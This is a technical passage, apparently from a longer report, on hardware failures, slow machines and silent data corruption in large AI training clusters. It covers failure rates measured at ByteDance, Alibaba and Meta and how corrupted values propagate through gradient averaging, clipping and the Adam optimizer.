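The percentages are simulated goodput. They pessimistically assume that each chip fails once a year, about six times as often as the GPUs in the Llama 3 run interrupted training. At 150,000 chips, that means a failure every three and a half minutes, yet the simulated cluster with 16 learners loses hardly any time. At the Llama 3 rate, a cluster would need roughly 870,000 chips to fail as often.

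Dividing the job among several learners works because a failure stops only one of them. Eight learners sharing 1.2 million chips have the same goodput, 88%, as a single elastic group on 150,000. Even when training never halts, goodput falls slightly below 100% because the failed learner's chips sit idle.

Another option is to compute everything more than once. SPARe assigns the same portion of the data to several groups, so that a step can finish even if some of them fail, and reorders the groups' work to avoid most of the duplication. In simulations with 200 to 1,000 groups, the cluster was available more than 90% of the time, but the groups did two to three times the necessary computation. Training time was 40–50% better than with the best version of simple duplication. This much extra computation makes sense only when failures are so frequent that the other methods no longer work, so few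 operators would choose it to guard against a hypothetical saboteur.

### Slow machines

Every GPU waits for the slowest one, so if t₁ is the time that GPU 1 takes to do its share of a step, and so on up to GPU N, then

step time = max(t₁, t₂, …, t_N) + time to exchange gradients

Occasional delays affect large jobs more than small ones. If each GPU has a one-in-100,000 chance of pausing during any given step, about 1% of steps will contain a pause on 1,000 GPUs, compared with about 63% on 100,000 GPUs.

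A persistent slowdown can waste more time than crashes. If one server makes every step 5% longer, the fast system in the earlier table loses more time to that server than to a crash every three hours. The recovery sequence doesn't help, because the job never stops.

A slow GPU reaches each exchange last, when the others are ready, so it spends the least time there. To find it, Meta's software adds up the time each GPU spends in exchanges and flags those with unusually low totals. The software analyzes more than 32,000 GPUs in less than 5 seconds, and collecting the data doesn't slow training. The 97.8% success rate applies only to jobs that had stopped completely, though. Salpekar and colleagues don't report how often the software identifies the right server in a job that is merely slow, which is probably harder because normal variation between GPUs can look similar.

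This comparison can only find a GPU that is slower than its neighbours. If a change such as the lower power limit Vashishtha describes slows all of them equally, no GPU arrives last. To detect the slowdown, the operator has to compare the whole job's speed with its own earlier speed or with a benchmark on hardware in known condition.

Changing the training method can also limit the damage. Meta's replicas still combine their gradients at every step, so one slow GPU holds up all of them. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a slow GPU delays only its own learner. The central program also gives less weight to learners that have processed less text, so that they don't pull the shared model towards their outdated versions. The simulated goodput figures don't measure these benefits, because they assume that all chips run at the same speed.

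Meta requires each replica to process all its assigned text exactly once, so a replica that fails much more often than the rest falls behind, and the others have to wait for it at the end of the run. Salpekar and colleagues say this is rare. If it did happen, the operator would see that the interruptions were concentrated in one part of the cluster.

### Where recovery stops working

Spares run out when many machines fail together. The number of machines under repair equals the failure rate multiplied by the repair time, so doubling both puts four times as many machines out of use. In the cluster that Quirk and colleagues modelled, two or three racks would normally be under repair, and 1.4% of the racks, or about 14, would be in reserve. That is enough for a bad week of ordinary failures, but a defect that disabled 5% of the racks would take out 51 and leave the job dozens short.

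The job would then have to wait for repairs or shrink. Shrinking leaves more machines idle than have failed, because the way engineers divide a model often requires racks in fixed groups within the same part of the data centre. If a job needs groups of eight racks and only seven healthy ones remain in a group, the job can't use those seven either. Quirk and colleagues call such racks stranded. In some of the arrangements they studied, stranding cancelled out the benefit of having fewer spares.

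Spares also don't help if they have the same defect as the machines they replace. An operator with a thousand spare GPUs may still be stuck if all of them run the same bad firmware. *AIReSim* (2026), a simulator for planning spare capacity, accounts for systematic failures, which keep recurring for the same underlying reason, as well as random ones.

Machines also share equipment, so one fault can stop many of them. One fault in the Beam run took down several racks. Racks on the same cooling loop can overheat together if the pump fails, and a power fault can shut down a whole building. ServerNews notes that stopping or starting a job can also overload the electrical equipment, because tens of thousands of GPUs stop or start drawing power at the same moment. The equipment that protects Meta's power supply from such jumps added 45 seconds to the stall in the 98,000-GPU test.

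Operators can limit the effect of a local outage by keeping all the GPUs of a replica in the same building. Meta does this, which also speeds up communication between the GPUs. The 12 replicas in the test occupied four buildings, so if they were spread evenly, losing one building would stop three replicas and leave nine running. If each replica had GPUs in every building, the same outage would stop all 12.

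Faults in the network between buildings are harder to contain. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a central layer of switches that connects the separate networks of the cluster's data centres and regions, with a capacity of 16–48 petabits (million billion bits) per second between each pair of regions. If those connections failed, healthy GPUs on both sides would be unable to combine their gradients. Meta has distributed this layer across regions, which should reduce the chance that a single fault disables it. Decoupled DiLoCo tolerates interrupted communication better because learners can keep training alone for a while, although their copies of the model drift further apart the longer the interruption lasts.

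When other recovery methods fail, a run can restart from a checkpoint in permanent storage. Meta's replicas usually recover by copying their state from each other, but this fails if all of them stop at once, and copies in memory are lost when the power goes out. In the system that Salpekar and colleagues describe, the job writes a full checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps, or roughly every 33 minutes. A power failure across the whole cluster would therefore erase about 17 minutes of training on average, in addition to the time needed to restart, which is a small loss unless it happens often.

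If the latest checkpoint is unusable, the run has to restart from an earlier one, provided the operator has kept it. Each checkpoint further back adds another 33 minutes of repeated work. An incomplete file is usually easy to recognise because it fails to load, but one that contains a silent error loads normally.

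## How a chip computes wrong answers without raising an alarm

A silent error occurs when a processor gets a calculation wrong and passes on the result without reporting a fault. To judge whether a cluster has too many of these errors, a defender who suspects tampering needs to know what causes them in ordinary chips and how many to expect.

### From a flaw in the silicon to a wrong number

A GPU does arithmetic by sending electrical signals through circuits. At each tick of the chip's clock, the signals must settle at values that stand for 0 or 1 so that the next circuit can read them. If a wire is stuck at one value, or a signal arrives slightly late, the next circuit reads a wrong bit and the computation continues.

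Some chips leave the factory with a defect that the manufacturer's tests missed. Others wear out as heavy use slowly changes the electrical properties of their circuits. A chip may also have a circuit path that is only just fast enough, so it usually works but fails when the chip runs hot or at low voltage. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults in training, adds that operators can expose such weaknesses by setting voltage and clock speed aggressively, and that some machines make errors only under heavy load.

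Error-correcting memory can't catch these mistakes because it computes its check bits from whatever number it receives. If an arithmetic unit multiplies 2 by 3 and gets 7, the memory stores 7 with valid check bits for 7, and later checks find no error.

The size of the error depends on which bit is wrong. Chips store most numbers in training as a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a fraction that holds the digits. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the lowest fraction bit of the number 1 changes it by about one ten-millionth, flipping the highest fraction bit turns it into 1.5, and flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into infinity. Software can easily check for infinity and for NaN ("not a number"), which a chip returns for impossible operations such as zero divided by zero. These checks miss an error like 1.5 because it is an ordinary number.

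Engineers distinguish transient errors from permanent faults. A transient error is a one-off event on sound hardware, such as when a particle produced by a cosmic ray flips a bit. Repeating the calculation gives the right answer, and the chip needs no repair. A permanent fault is a lasting defect in a particular chip, but the chip may still give correct answers nearly all the time.

Permanent faults seem to cause most of the silent corruption in training. Every silent error that Lei and colleagues caught at ByteDance recurred on the same GPU, sometimes within seconds and sometimes days later. After a diagnostic tool flagged one GPU for a memory fault, they restarted it and it passed all its tests. A month later the corruption came back, and the tool reported the same fault. Meta (2025) estimates that silent corruption affects about one device in a thousand, while bit flips of the kind cosmic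 rays cause had fallen to about one in a million.

### How data-centre operators discovered the problem

Most software relies on the assumption that a processor either works or visibly stops. Meta and Google both published evidence against this in 2021. At Meta, a machine occasionally computed the size of a file as zero, which made a database lose files. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a study of servers at the Chinese cloud company Alibaba, describes the case and notes that Meta's engineers could need months to trace such an error.

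*Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju and other Google engineers, 2021) described "mercurial" processor cores, which made errors that factory tests had not revealed. A core is one of the independent processors inside a CPU, a computer's general-purpose chip. Small changes to a program could make it much more or less reliable on a mercurial core, because the changes altered which circuits the program used.

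One mercurial core made a consistent mistake when encrypting data and reversed it when decrypting. The data looked fine when that core did both jobs, but came out as gibberish when any other core decrypted it. Checking a result on the core that produced it can therefore miss the error. SRE Weekly's *Issue #273*, a newsletter for engineers who run large services, highlighted this example from the paper. Google reported a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines.

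The first precise rate came from Alibaba, where Wang and colleagues tested more than a million CPUs in 28 data centres over 32 months and found that 3.61 in every 10,000 produced silent errors. Tests before the machines entered service caught 90% of the faulty CPUs. Newer CPU designs were no better than older ones. The rate for individual designs ranged from 0.08 to 9.29 per 10,000, so a rate measured on one design does not reliably predict the rate for another.

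The team also studied 27 faulty CPUs. On one, a particular test failed only above 59°C, which was well within the chip's permitted range. The chip idled at about 45°C, and several days of testing below 59°C never reproduced the error. Another CPU had a core that made errors only when neighbouring cores were busy, because they shared its cooling and warmed it up.

Most of the flipped bits in Alibaba's CPUs were in the fraction part of the number, so many errors were small. In 64-bit calculations, 99.9% of errors changed the number by less than 0.02%, while about 80% of those in 32-bit calculations changed it by less than 5%.

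CPUs do little of the arithmetic in AI training, but the manufacturing problem extends to other chips. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, report from Google that defective chips pass factory testing at least ten times as often as industry targets allow, across every type of computing chip in data centres.

### ByteDance's 23 defective GPUs

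Evidence about real GPU faults in training is much newer. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 GPUs from ByteDance's clusters with confirmed silent errors. Ten had failed stress tests that used real training workloads. The other 13 were found when training jobs running on them crashed or began to behave strangely.

The crashes looked like software bugs. In one job, a faulty GPU miscalculated a table that directs data to different parts of the model. The program stopped a few operations later at a correct line of code, with a message about mismatched sizes. ByteDance's engineers often spent days or weeks looking for a bug in the software before they suspected the hardware.

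A quarter of the faults showed up in ByteDance's tests before deployment. Another quarter appeared within two months of deployment, another 10% within six months, and the remaining 40% after about a year. The error rate usually rose once a GPU had started to fail. According to the manufacturer's analysis, repeated intensive computation gradually changes the electrical resistance of the arithmetic circuits until they produce wrong results.

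Zheng and colleagues conclude that wear, not faulty manufacturing, causes the errors. The timing alone doesn't prove this, because a GPU that has made rare errors since its first day might also go unnoticed for a year. The rising error rates are better evidence. The contrast with Alibaba, where tests before service caught 90% of the faulty CPUs, may partly reflect how ByteDance chose its sample. The GPUs came from a production cluster, so any that failed earlier checks by a supplier or data centre would already have been excluded.

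Four GPUs first gave a wrong result in general matrix multiplication, four in a routine for models built from specialised sub-networks, and three in attention, the operation by which a language model relates words to each other. The remaining 12 were spread evenly over six other kinds of operation, some as simple as taking an average.

The team then ran matrix multiplication in six number formats on the four GPUs that had first failed at it. Three of the four gave wrong answers in 32-bit arithmetic and three in 64-bit. Two also failed in two of the formats that the GPU's dedicated matrix circuits handle. All four gave correct answers in both 16-bit formats, and training does most of its matrix multiplication in 16 bits. The researchers suggest that circuits for high precision are more vulnerable because they are larger and contain more transistors.

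The 16-bit result is reassuring only for those four chips. Lei and colleagues traced a different GPU's errors to a 16-bit matrix instruction on one of its processing blocks. The block's matrix circuits computed wrong answers from the same inputs that its ordinary arithmetic circuits handled correctly. In an output of 768 by 2,048 numbers, the errors formed a regular grid, mostly in runs of four adjacent values.

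The error rate also depended on the numbers a GPU was multiplying. Zheng and colleagues tested three defective GPUs over a range of inputs. In 32-bit arithmetic, two made errors across the whole range, and the third made errors only when the inputs fell within certain bands. In 64-bit arithmetic, one GPU got every result wrong and took 50 times as long as normal, while another was wrong less than 1% of the time.

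The size of the errors differed just as much. One GPU's results were off by less than 0.001 on average, and another's by amounts on the order of 10,000. Lei and colleagues found a GPU on which a calculation that should have given about −8.6 × 10²⁰ sometimes returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

Zheng and colleagues measured how often each fault recurred by rerunning the workload that had first raised suspicion, with identical inputs, and counting the share of reruns that produced a wrong result. On some GPUs every rerun failed, while on others as few as one in a hundred million did. No stress test of a fixed length can rule out a fault that rare.

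Apart from their wrong answers, the defective GPUs looked healthy. The number of memory errors that ECC recorded was unrelated to the number of silent errors. Clock speeds, temperatures, performance counters and the chips' error reports matched those of healthy GPUs. Alibaba's finding that heat can trigger errors doesn't contradict this, because a defective GPU can make errors at temperatures that are normal for healthy ones. Operators therefore have to check the results of the computations to find these faults.

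Memory may sometimes cause these errors, however. Lei and colleagues found one GPU that saved an intermediate result during the forward pass and read it back with a single bit changed. ECC should have corrected the error but didn't even report it, which suggests that the protection had failed.

### Error patterns in a simulated GPU

Field studies can't easily show which circuit inside a chip went wrong, so Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in a data-centre GPU for *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*. The work, done mostly at Nvidia, modelled the GPU down to its logic gates, the elementary circuits that combine bits. Even with the model reduced to two of the GPU's processing blocks, the simulations took more than three million hours of computing time.

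In each simulation, the researchers permanently fixed one point in the circuitry at 0 or 1 and ran one of 63 small test programs. They compared the contents of memory with those of a fault-free run. About 25,000 simulations ended in silent corruption, and 28,000 in a reported error or a program that hung. Nearly half of the faults that visibly affected the outcome gave no warning.

The silent cases contained 600 million corrupted values:

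| What the correct value became | Share of corrupted values |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.7% |
| Some other ordinary number | 48.3% |
| Infinity or NaN | 1.0% |

A check for infinity and NaN would detect only one corrupted value in a hundred. It might still detect more than one faulty calculation in a hundred, because a single infinity among many wrong numbers is enough to flag the calculation as faulty.

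In Nvidia's GPUs, fewer than 40% of the errors that turned a value into another number involved just one flipped bit. In Alibaba's CPUs, 72–98% did, depending on the number format. Researchers who test how well software withstands faults often flip one random bit at a time, which the Nvidia results suggest is unrealistic for GPUs. The flips in Nvidia's GPUs were most common in the low bits of the fraction and least common in the exponent, probably because the circuits that compute exponents are simpler. Exponent flips were rare in Alibaba's CPUs too.

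How much output a fault corrupted depended on its location. Faults in the control circuits, which schedule the work, often corrupted 20–75% of a processing block's output, mostly by leaving zeros. Each fault in the arithmetic circuits corrupted fewer values, but those circuits take up most of the chip's area, so there are more places where a fault can occur. Wrong values also tended to recur at regular intervals, such as every 8 or 16 positions in memory, because a GPU processes data in groups of 32 parallel threads that share circuits. The grid of errors on ByteDance's GPU fits this pattern.

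The simulation differs from real faults in some ways. It made every fault permanent, while a faulty GPU may compute correctly millions of times between errors, and it left out signals that arrive late. Tung and colleagues argue that these differences matter little for the pattern of errors, since a wrong bit spreads through the same circuits whatever caused it. The share of zeros is probably the result that applies least to real training. The test programs' memory started out filled with zeros, so a calculation that never ran left zeros behind. In a training job, the same fault could leave data from an earlier calculation.

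### How many silent faults to expect

The best measurement of the natural rate in training also comes from ByteDance. Lei and colleagues used AEGIS, software that checks selected calculations while a model trains, over 35 million GPU-hours. It caught 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, or one faulty GPU for every 2.7 million GPU-hours, which is about 300 years of work by a single chip.

A run on 100,000 GPUs for 90 days uses 100,000 × 90 × 24 = 216 million GPU-hours, about 6.2 times as many. At ByteDance's rate, the operator should expect

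faulty GPUs = 13 × 216/35 ≈ 80

incidents = 18 × 216/35 ≈ 110

or slightly more than one incident a day. At the Llama 3 rate, the same run would also have about 4,300 unexpected interruptions of all kinds.

| Count | Observed | GPU-hours | Scaled to 100,000 GPUs for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, all incidents | 18 | 35 million | 111 |
| ByteDance, different faulty GPUs | 13 | 35 million | 80 |
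| ByteDance, incidents that visibly disrupted training | 3 | 35 million | 19 |
| Llama 3, interruptions due to silent corruption | 6 | 21.2 million | 61 |

The Llama 3 run had roughly half as many incidents per GPU-hour as ByteDance's jobs, but about three times as many visible failures per GPU-hour. The two companies counted different things. Meta's six incidents all interrupted the run, whereas only three of ByteDance's 18 caused a visible failure, such as an unexpected NaN in the loss.

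Two other figures are of the same order of magnitude. Meta's rate of one device in a thousand would mean 100 faulty chips in a cluster of 100,000, though Meta doesn't say over what period. Google reported a silent error every week or two while training its Gemini models, according to Tung and colleagues. At ByteDance's rate, a cluster of roughly 6,000 to 12,000 chips would have errors that often, but Google's chips have a different design and may not fail at the same rate.

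All these estimates rest on very few events. If faults occur at random, a count of 13 is compatible with a true average of about 7 to 22. For the larger run, that means between about 43 and 137 faulty GPUs. An operator who found 120 could not conclude from ByteDance's data that the number was abnormal.

The counts also leave out faults that nobody caught. To keep the slowdown below 1%, AEGIS checked only a sample of some calculations and ignored others. ByteDance found one more faulty GPU by other means, and its fault affected a part of the model that AEGIS didn't cover. Periodic reruns of whole training tasks turned up no others. Another GPU set off six warnings in a month, but no test reproduced its fault, so it isn't among the 13.

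ByteDance had also stress-tested its GPUs before using them, which removed the obviously bad ones, but this screening was far from complete. When the team reran the manufacturer's thorough diagnostics on eight machines with known silent errors, the diagnostics detected errors on two of them. An operator who screens less carefully would start a run with more faulty chips than ByteDance did.

The rate also fell over time as ByteDance removed the faulty GPUs, with 13 of the 18 incidents in the first half of the deployment and five in the second. If the halves contained equal numbers of GPU-hours, the first half's rate would give 160 incidents in the 90-day run and the second half's rate would give 62. A cluster whose faulty GPUs have recently been removed should therefore have fewer incidents than a new one.

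Ageing has the opposite effect. A set of 10,000 GPUs, about the size of ByteDance's large jobs, would accumulate 35 million GPU-hours in less than five months. If 40% of faults appear only after about a year, as in the study of 23 GPUs, a measurement that short would miss many of them.

Researchers at Stanford and Google reworked existing CPU tests to check individual instructions, then ran them on more than 3,000 servers. The new checks found 39% more defective servers than the tests' original checks, according to the abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *Detecting Defect-Induced Silent Data Corruptions in CPUs* (2026). Earlier CPU surveys probably missed many faulty machines, and GPU surveys, which are newer, may have too.

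An operator with a complete list of defective chips would still not know how many wrong numbers they had produced, as Dimitris Gizopoulos, a computer architect at the University of Athens, points out on the blog Computer Architecture Today. The number depends on how often a program uses the defective circuit while the defect is active, and nobody has measured that across a data centre. One of ByteDance's incidents could involve a single wrong number or a great many. Gizopoulos also expects companies to publish little more, because they treat failure rates as trade secrets.

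## What silent errors do to a model in training

A wrong number harms a model only if it changes the model's parameters, and it must first pass through several stages of a training step. Some stages shrink the error and others let it persist, which is why faulty chips can ruin one run and leave another unharmed.

### From one wrong number to the shared update

If a GPU gets one multiplication wrong in the forward pass, it produces a wrong activation, an intermediate result that one layer passes to the next. Later layers rescale their inputs to a standard size and mix each value with thousands of others, which often hides the error. If it survives, the chips that share this copy of the model predict the next token slightly wrongly and compute slightly wrong gradients. An error in the backward pass goes straight into the gradients.

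Up to this point, only one copy of the model has used the wrong value. The gradient average then passes the error on to all N copies but shrinks it from e to e/N.

*From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026), a paper about checking the work of AI research agents, tested this on real hardware. After an all-reduce, one worker's deviation measured 0.00193 with two workers, 0.00096 with four and 0.00048 with eight, halving each time as the formula predicts.

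Dilution means that no single small error matters much, but it doesn't make a bigger cluster safer against small errors, because N times as many chips also make about N times as many errors. For large errors, the outcome depends on how far a flipped bit can move a number. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for bfloat16, a common 16-bit training format with eight exponent bits. Flipping one of those bits from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, depending on the bit's position. The next table applies this rule to one gradient in a run with 512 copies, assuming that all copies would otherwise have the same value.

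| The flip multiplies the value by | Error left in the average, relative to the correct value |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% |
| 16 | 3% |
| 256 | 50% |
| 65,536 | 128 times the correct value |
| 4.3 billion | 8.4 million times the correct value |

Errors in the first two rows disappear in the ordinary variation between steps, while those in the last two overwhelm the contributions of the other 511 copies. Few bit flips produce errors between these sizes, which partly explains why accidental errors tend to have either no visible effect or a dramatic one.

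A flip from 1 to 0 shrinks the number instead, so the average loses at most one copy's share of that gradient. Xia and colleagues use this asymmetry as a defence. They multiply the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass, which enlarges all the gradients so that more of their high exponent bits are already 1. They divide the gradients by the same factor before the update, so the training itself is unchanged.

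### What clipping limits and what the optimizer keeps

Most large runs also use gradient clipping, which limits the gradient's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the norm exceeds a threshold τ, often 1, the software multiplies every entry by τ/norm.

Gradient clipping limits the length of an update but doesn't correct its direction. Suppose the correct gradient has a norm of 1 and an error adds 1,000 to one entry. The norm rises to about 1,000, so clipping to a norm of 1 divides every entry by about 1,000. The wrong entry ends up near 1, and the rest of the gradient shrinks to a thousandth of its correct size. The step makes almost no useful progress and pushes one parameter the wrong way. That push is large for a single parameter, because in a model with a billion parameters and a gradient norm of 1, a typical entry is about 0.00003.

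Altenbernd and Wiesner found that when the gradient norm itself becomes infinite, the clipping factor τ/norm is zero, so clipping erases the entire gradient, including the contributions of healthy GPUs. The optimizer still updates the parameters in that step, using only its state from earlier steps.

The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for each parameter. One tracks the gradient g and the other its square:

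m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then moves the parameter by −η × m/√v, where η is the learning rate. (This leaves out small corrections that don't affect the argument.) Dividing by √v makes steps similar in size for parameters with large and small gradients, normally no more than about η.

With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the settings in Altenbernd and Wiesner's experiments, if a spike of size s is much larger than the parameter's ordinary gradients, it leaves m at 0.1s and √v at about 0.032s. The parameter then moves by about 3.2η, however large s is. Over the following steps, m shrinks by 10% a step while v barely changes, so the parameter keeps moving in the wrong direction, by about 32η in total.

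The spike then slows learning, because v stays inflated long after m has recovered. After a spike 1,000 times the ordinary gradient, √v is about 32 times too large, so the parameter learns at about one thirtieth of its normal speed. The spike's contribution to v takes about 6,900 steps to decay to the ordinary level. With β₂ = 0.95, which some developers use, the wrong movement totals about 6η and the contribution decays in roughly 200 steps.

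Without clipping, a single corrupted gradient can stop training altogether. In one of Altenbernd and Wiesner's runs, it drove v to infinity, after which m/√v was zero and the affected parameters stopped updating. With clipping on, the same faults caused repeated bumps in the loss, but training continued.

### When one copy stops matching the others

An error can also occur after the averaging, while one GPU is applying the update to its own parameters. Averaging can't dilute this error, and the GPU's copy now differs from the others by some amount δ. All copies add the same update at every later step, so the difference remains.

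The odd copy then computes its gradients from slightly wrong parameters, which adds a small error, diluted by averaging, to the update every copy receives at each step. If the software saves its checkpoint from the odd copy and the run later restarts from it, all the copies take on δ and match again. Meta's method of letting a failed replica copy its state from a healthy one would spread δ in the same way if the source replica were the odd one.

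Some training methods periodically average the parameters across copies of the model, which pulls the copies back together. *Agora* (2026), on training a model across computers connected by the internet, reports that copies drifted apart when some averaging rounds partly failed. The drift had no measurable effect on the training loss.

An error that occurs before the averaging leaves the copies identical to each other but different from the model a fault-free run would have produced. In *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, the copies agreed in all 96 data-parallel runs. In one run on eight workers, all 63 recorded loss values matched the reference run's bit for bit, although 30,411 parameters differed.

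### Training on machines with real faults

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they failed tests for silent errors. They paired each one with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both at once. The software ran every operation in a fixed order, so any difference had to come from the faulty hardware.

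The team separated new errors from the consequences of old ones by overwriting the faulty machine's results with the healthy machine's at chosen points. When they did this after each part of a layer, fault rates differed greatly between machines. On the worst machine, nearly 3% of the numbers leaving the attention modules in the forward pass were wrong. On several others, fewer than one in 100 million were wrong, and three machines made no errors in this test. The errors came in bursts separated by long stretches without any.

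The team then let errors build up within a single training step and corrected the parameters at the end. The largest gradient error, from the worst step on the worst machine, was 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient. In a real run, averaging would reduce this error.

In the third test, the team let the errors accumulate while pretraining a model with the same architecture as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The loss on every faulty machine was nearly identical to the healthy machine's, but the parameters drifted steadily away. On one machine, nothing differed for the first 450 steps, then the parameters began to diverge quickly.

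The parameters drifted from those of the error-free run at about the same speed on most machines, even though the machines' error rates differed enormously. Ma and colleagues infer that an error mainly nudges training onto another path, and that the shape of the loss surface then drives the two models apart. The resulting model isn't necessarily worse, since changing the random order of the training data also leads to different parameters.

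Researchers tested the effect of faulty machines by fine-tuning Mistral 7B, an existing open model, on question-answering tasks. Most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more often than the answers of two healthy runs with different random data orderings differed from each other.

In one severe exception, a faulty machine's model scored zero on a reading-comprehension test, while the healthy machine's model scored 90.8%. The loss had spiked near the end of fine-tuning, leaving the model no time to recover. Two other machines had loss spikes midway through the same task, and their models still reached 90.3%.

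The tests probably overstate the effect a single bad machine would have on a large run, because each model trained entirely on one machine, with no copies on healthy machines to dilute the errors. They may also understate it, because the runs were short and the checks lowered the load on the chips, which seemed to make errors rarer.

Three members of the team then examined how the training settings affect the damage, using 12 faulty machines and runs of 5,000 steps. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* reports these final losses:

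| Training settings | Loss on a healthy machine | Worst result on a faulty machine | Machines with a loss more than 0.5% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.675 | 0.17% higher | 0 |
| Learning rate 10 times higher | 2.613 | Training diverged | 5 |
| β₂ = 0.999 instead of 0.95 | 2.758 | 3.08% higher | 6 |
| Learning rate 10 times higher, starting from a healthy checkpoint at step 2,000 | 2.607 | 0.05% higher | 0 |

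The researchers conclude that silent errors do the most harm when training is already unstable. Raising β₂ made the loss less steady even on healthy machines. It also gave Adam a longer record of past spikes, which may have added to the harm, as the arithmetic above suggests. The high learning rate caused hardly any trouble after a healthy start (last row), so the early steps were the most vulnerable.

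In these tests, the highest learning rate gave a lower loss on a healthy machine than the standard one did. Developers therefore have good reason to train close to the point of instability, where faulty hardware does the most harm.

One machine made no errors with the standard model but produced NaN values when it trained a wider one. Even with the affected steps skipped, the run diverged after about 1,500 steps. In less extreme cases, clipping each gradient entry separately, in addition to the usual norm clipping, reduced the gap between faulty and healthy machines. Many of the clipping limits also made training on the healthy machine slightly worse.

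### Injecting faults on purpose

Faults in real machines can't be switched on and off, so other researchers introduce errors into healthy training runs. Altenbernd and Wiesner did this on a single GPU by flipping chosen bits inside its matrix multiplications. In their smallest model, with 60 million parameters, only errors in the exponent of a number, not its sign or fraction, had a noticeable effect on the loss.

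Nearly all the lasting damage came from faults in the backward pass, where the gradient norm jumped from about 2 to as much as 10¹⁹. Faults in the forward pass caused spikes that disappeared at once.

The damage also depended strongly on how often the fault occurred. After 1,000 steps, the loss was 4.30 without faults. It was 7.38 with a fault in every step, 4.77 with one in ten steps, 4.33 with one in 100, and 4.30 with one in 1,000.

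The team then trained three models for 10,000 steps with the kinds of faults that had done the most damage. A fault occurred about once every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps.

| Model size (parameters) | Loss without faults | Loss with faults |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 |

The healthy runs reached the faulty runs' final loss 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier. Each faulty run had about 100 faults, so each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps on average. When the researchers repeated any step whose parameter update had jumped suspiciously, the final loss matched that of the healthy runs, and training took only about 1% longer.

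As a rough estimate, a 90-day run on 100,000 GPUs would have about 110 incidents of silent corruption at ByteDance's rate. If each set the run back by 40 steps of 20 seconds, the total delay would be about a day. The true figure could be much lower, because the experiment used unusually damaging faults and had no healthy copies to dilute them. It could also be higher, because one incident on a real GPU may include many wrong results.

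Xia and colleagues tested whether the errors that cause the largest spikes in the loss are also the ones that do lasting harm. They trained two small models of about 130 million parameters and corrupted 100,000 values on one GPU in 1% of the steps. For each part of the model, they recorded the largest rise in the loss during the run and the rise that remained at the end, and compared both with the variation between repeated healthy runs.

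The parts of the model ranked differently on the two measures. In attention, the model computes "queries" and "keys" to decide which earlier words are relevant to each word, and "values" that carry those words' content. Errors in the values, and in the layers that process them further, caused large spikes in the loss that mostly faded as later healthy steps corrected the model. Errors in the queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but left the largest gap at the end. The researchers' explanation is that these errors change which words the model learns from without producing unusually large numbers.

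In the backward pass, where an error occurred hardly mattered. Most gradient errors did similar harm, and the amount depended mainly on the exponents of the affected numbers.

The experiment can't show whether the gap would close over the next 100,000 steps, because the runs covered only 800 to 950 steps after the first fault and faults kept occurring throughout. In a further test on models with 0.6 and 1.2 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues corrupted ten values in almost every step, which raised the final loss by about 0.02. Their protection method, which combines the scaling trick with extra checks on the forward pass, removed nearly all of that increase.

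### Spikes and polluted checkpoints in production

In a cruder test with errors on a much larger scale, Zheng and colleagues at ByteDance changed 10% of the values in a training job by 1% or by 10% and compared the loss with that of an unmodified run over 6,000 steps. The loss at first differed by less than 0.1, or 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. This shows that the loss is a poor way to detect such errors, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. In Altenbernd and Wiesner's experiment, a gap in loss of about 0.1 was equivalent to thousands of training steps.

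In another case, the loss spiked suddenly during a ByteDance training run, so engineers restarted it from the same checkpoint, ten runs in all. The loss spiked in the first two runs but not the next two, then spiked in runs 5, 6, 8 and 9 at different steps from the earlier spikes. A software bug would normally cause a failure at the same point each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware, stopped training and took the affected machines offline to look for a defective GPU.

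Such a spike may leave polluted checkpoints, which are saved copies of the training state that already contain the error. A checkpoint includes Adam's running averages as well as the parameters, so restarting from a polluted one also restores the averages that the spike distorted. The operator has to go back to a checkpoint from before the first wrong number, which can be well before the first visible symptom. When ByteDance deliberately injected faults, the ones that became visible in the loss took an average of 127 steps to do so.

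At Meta's interval of 100 steps between full checkpoints, a delay of 127 steps would always contaminate the latest checkpoint and sometimes the one before it. Returning to a checkpoint from before the error would usually lose no more than about an hour and a half of training. Lei and colleagues describe a loss spike in a run on about 10,000 GPUs. The loss returned to normal after the operator removed the faulty GPU and resumed training.

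The cost rises steeply if the fault shows itself rarely. Zheng and colleagues give optimistic estimates, expressed as shares of the cost of a full training run:

| Chance per step that the fault visibly changes the loss | Expected steps until it does | Polluted checkpoints | Cost of retraining | Cost of finding the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 at most | 0.011% | 0.029% |
| 10% | 10 | 1 at most | 0.020% | 0.29% |
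| 1% | 100 | About 1 | 0.11% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 or more | 1.5% | 29% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 10 or more | 1.5% | 290% |

Repeating the lost training is cheap in every row of the table. Finding the fault by rerunning the job costs far more, up to nearly three times as much as the whole training run, but ByteDance has since developed a much faster way to locate the faulty GPU.

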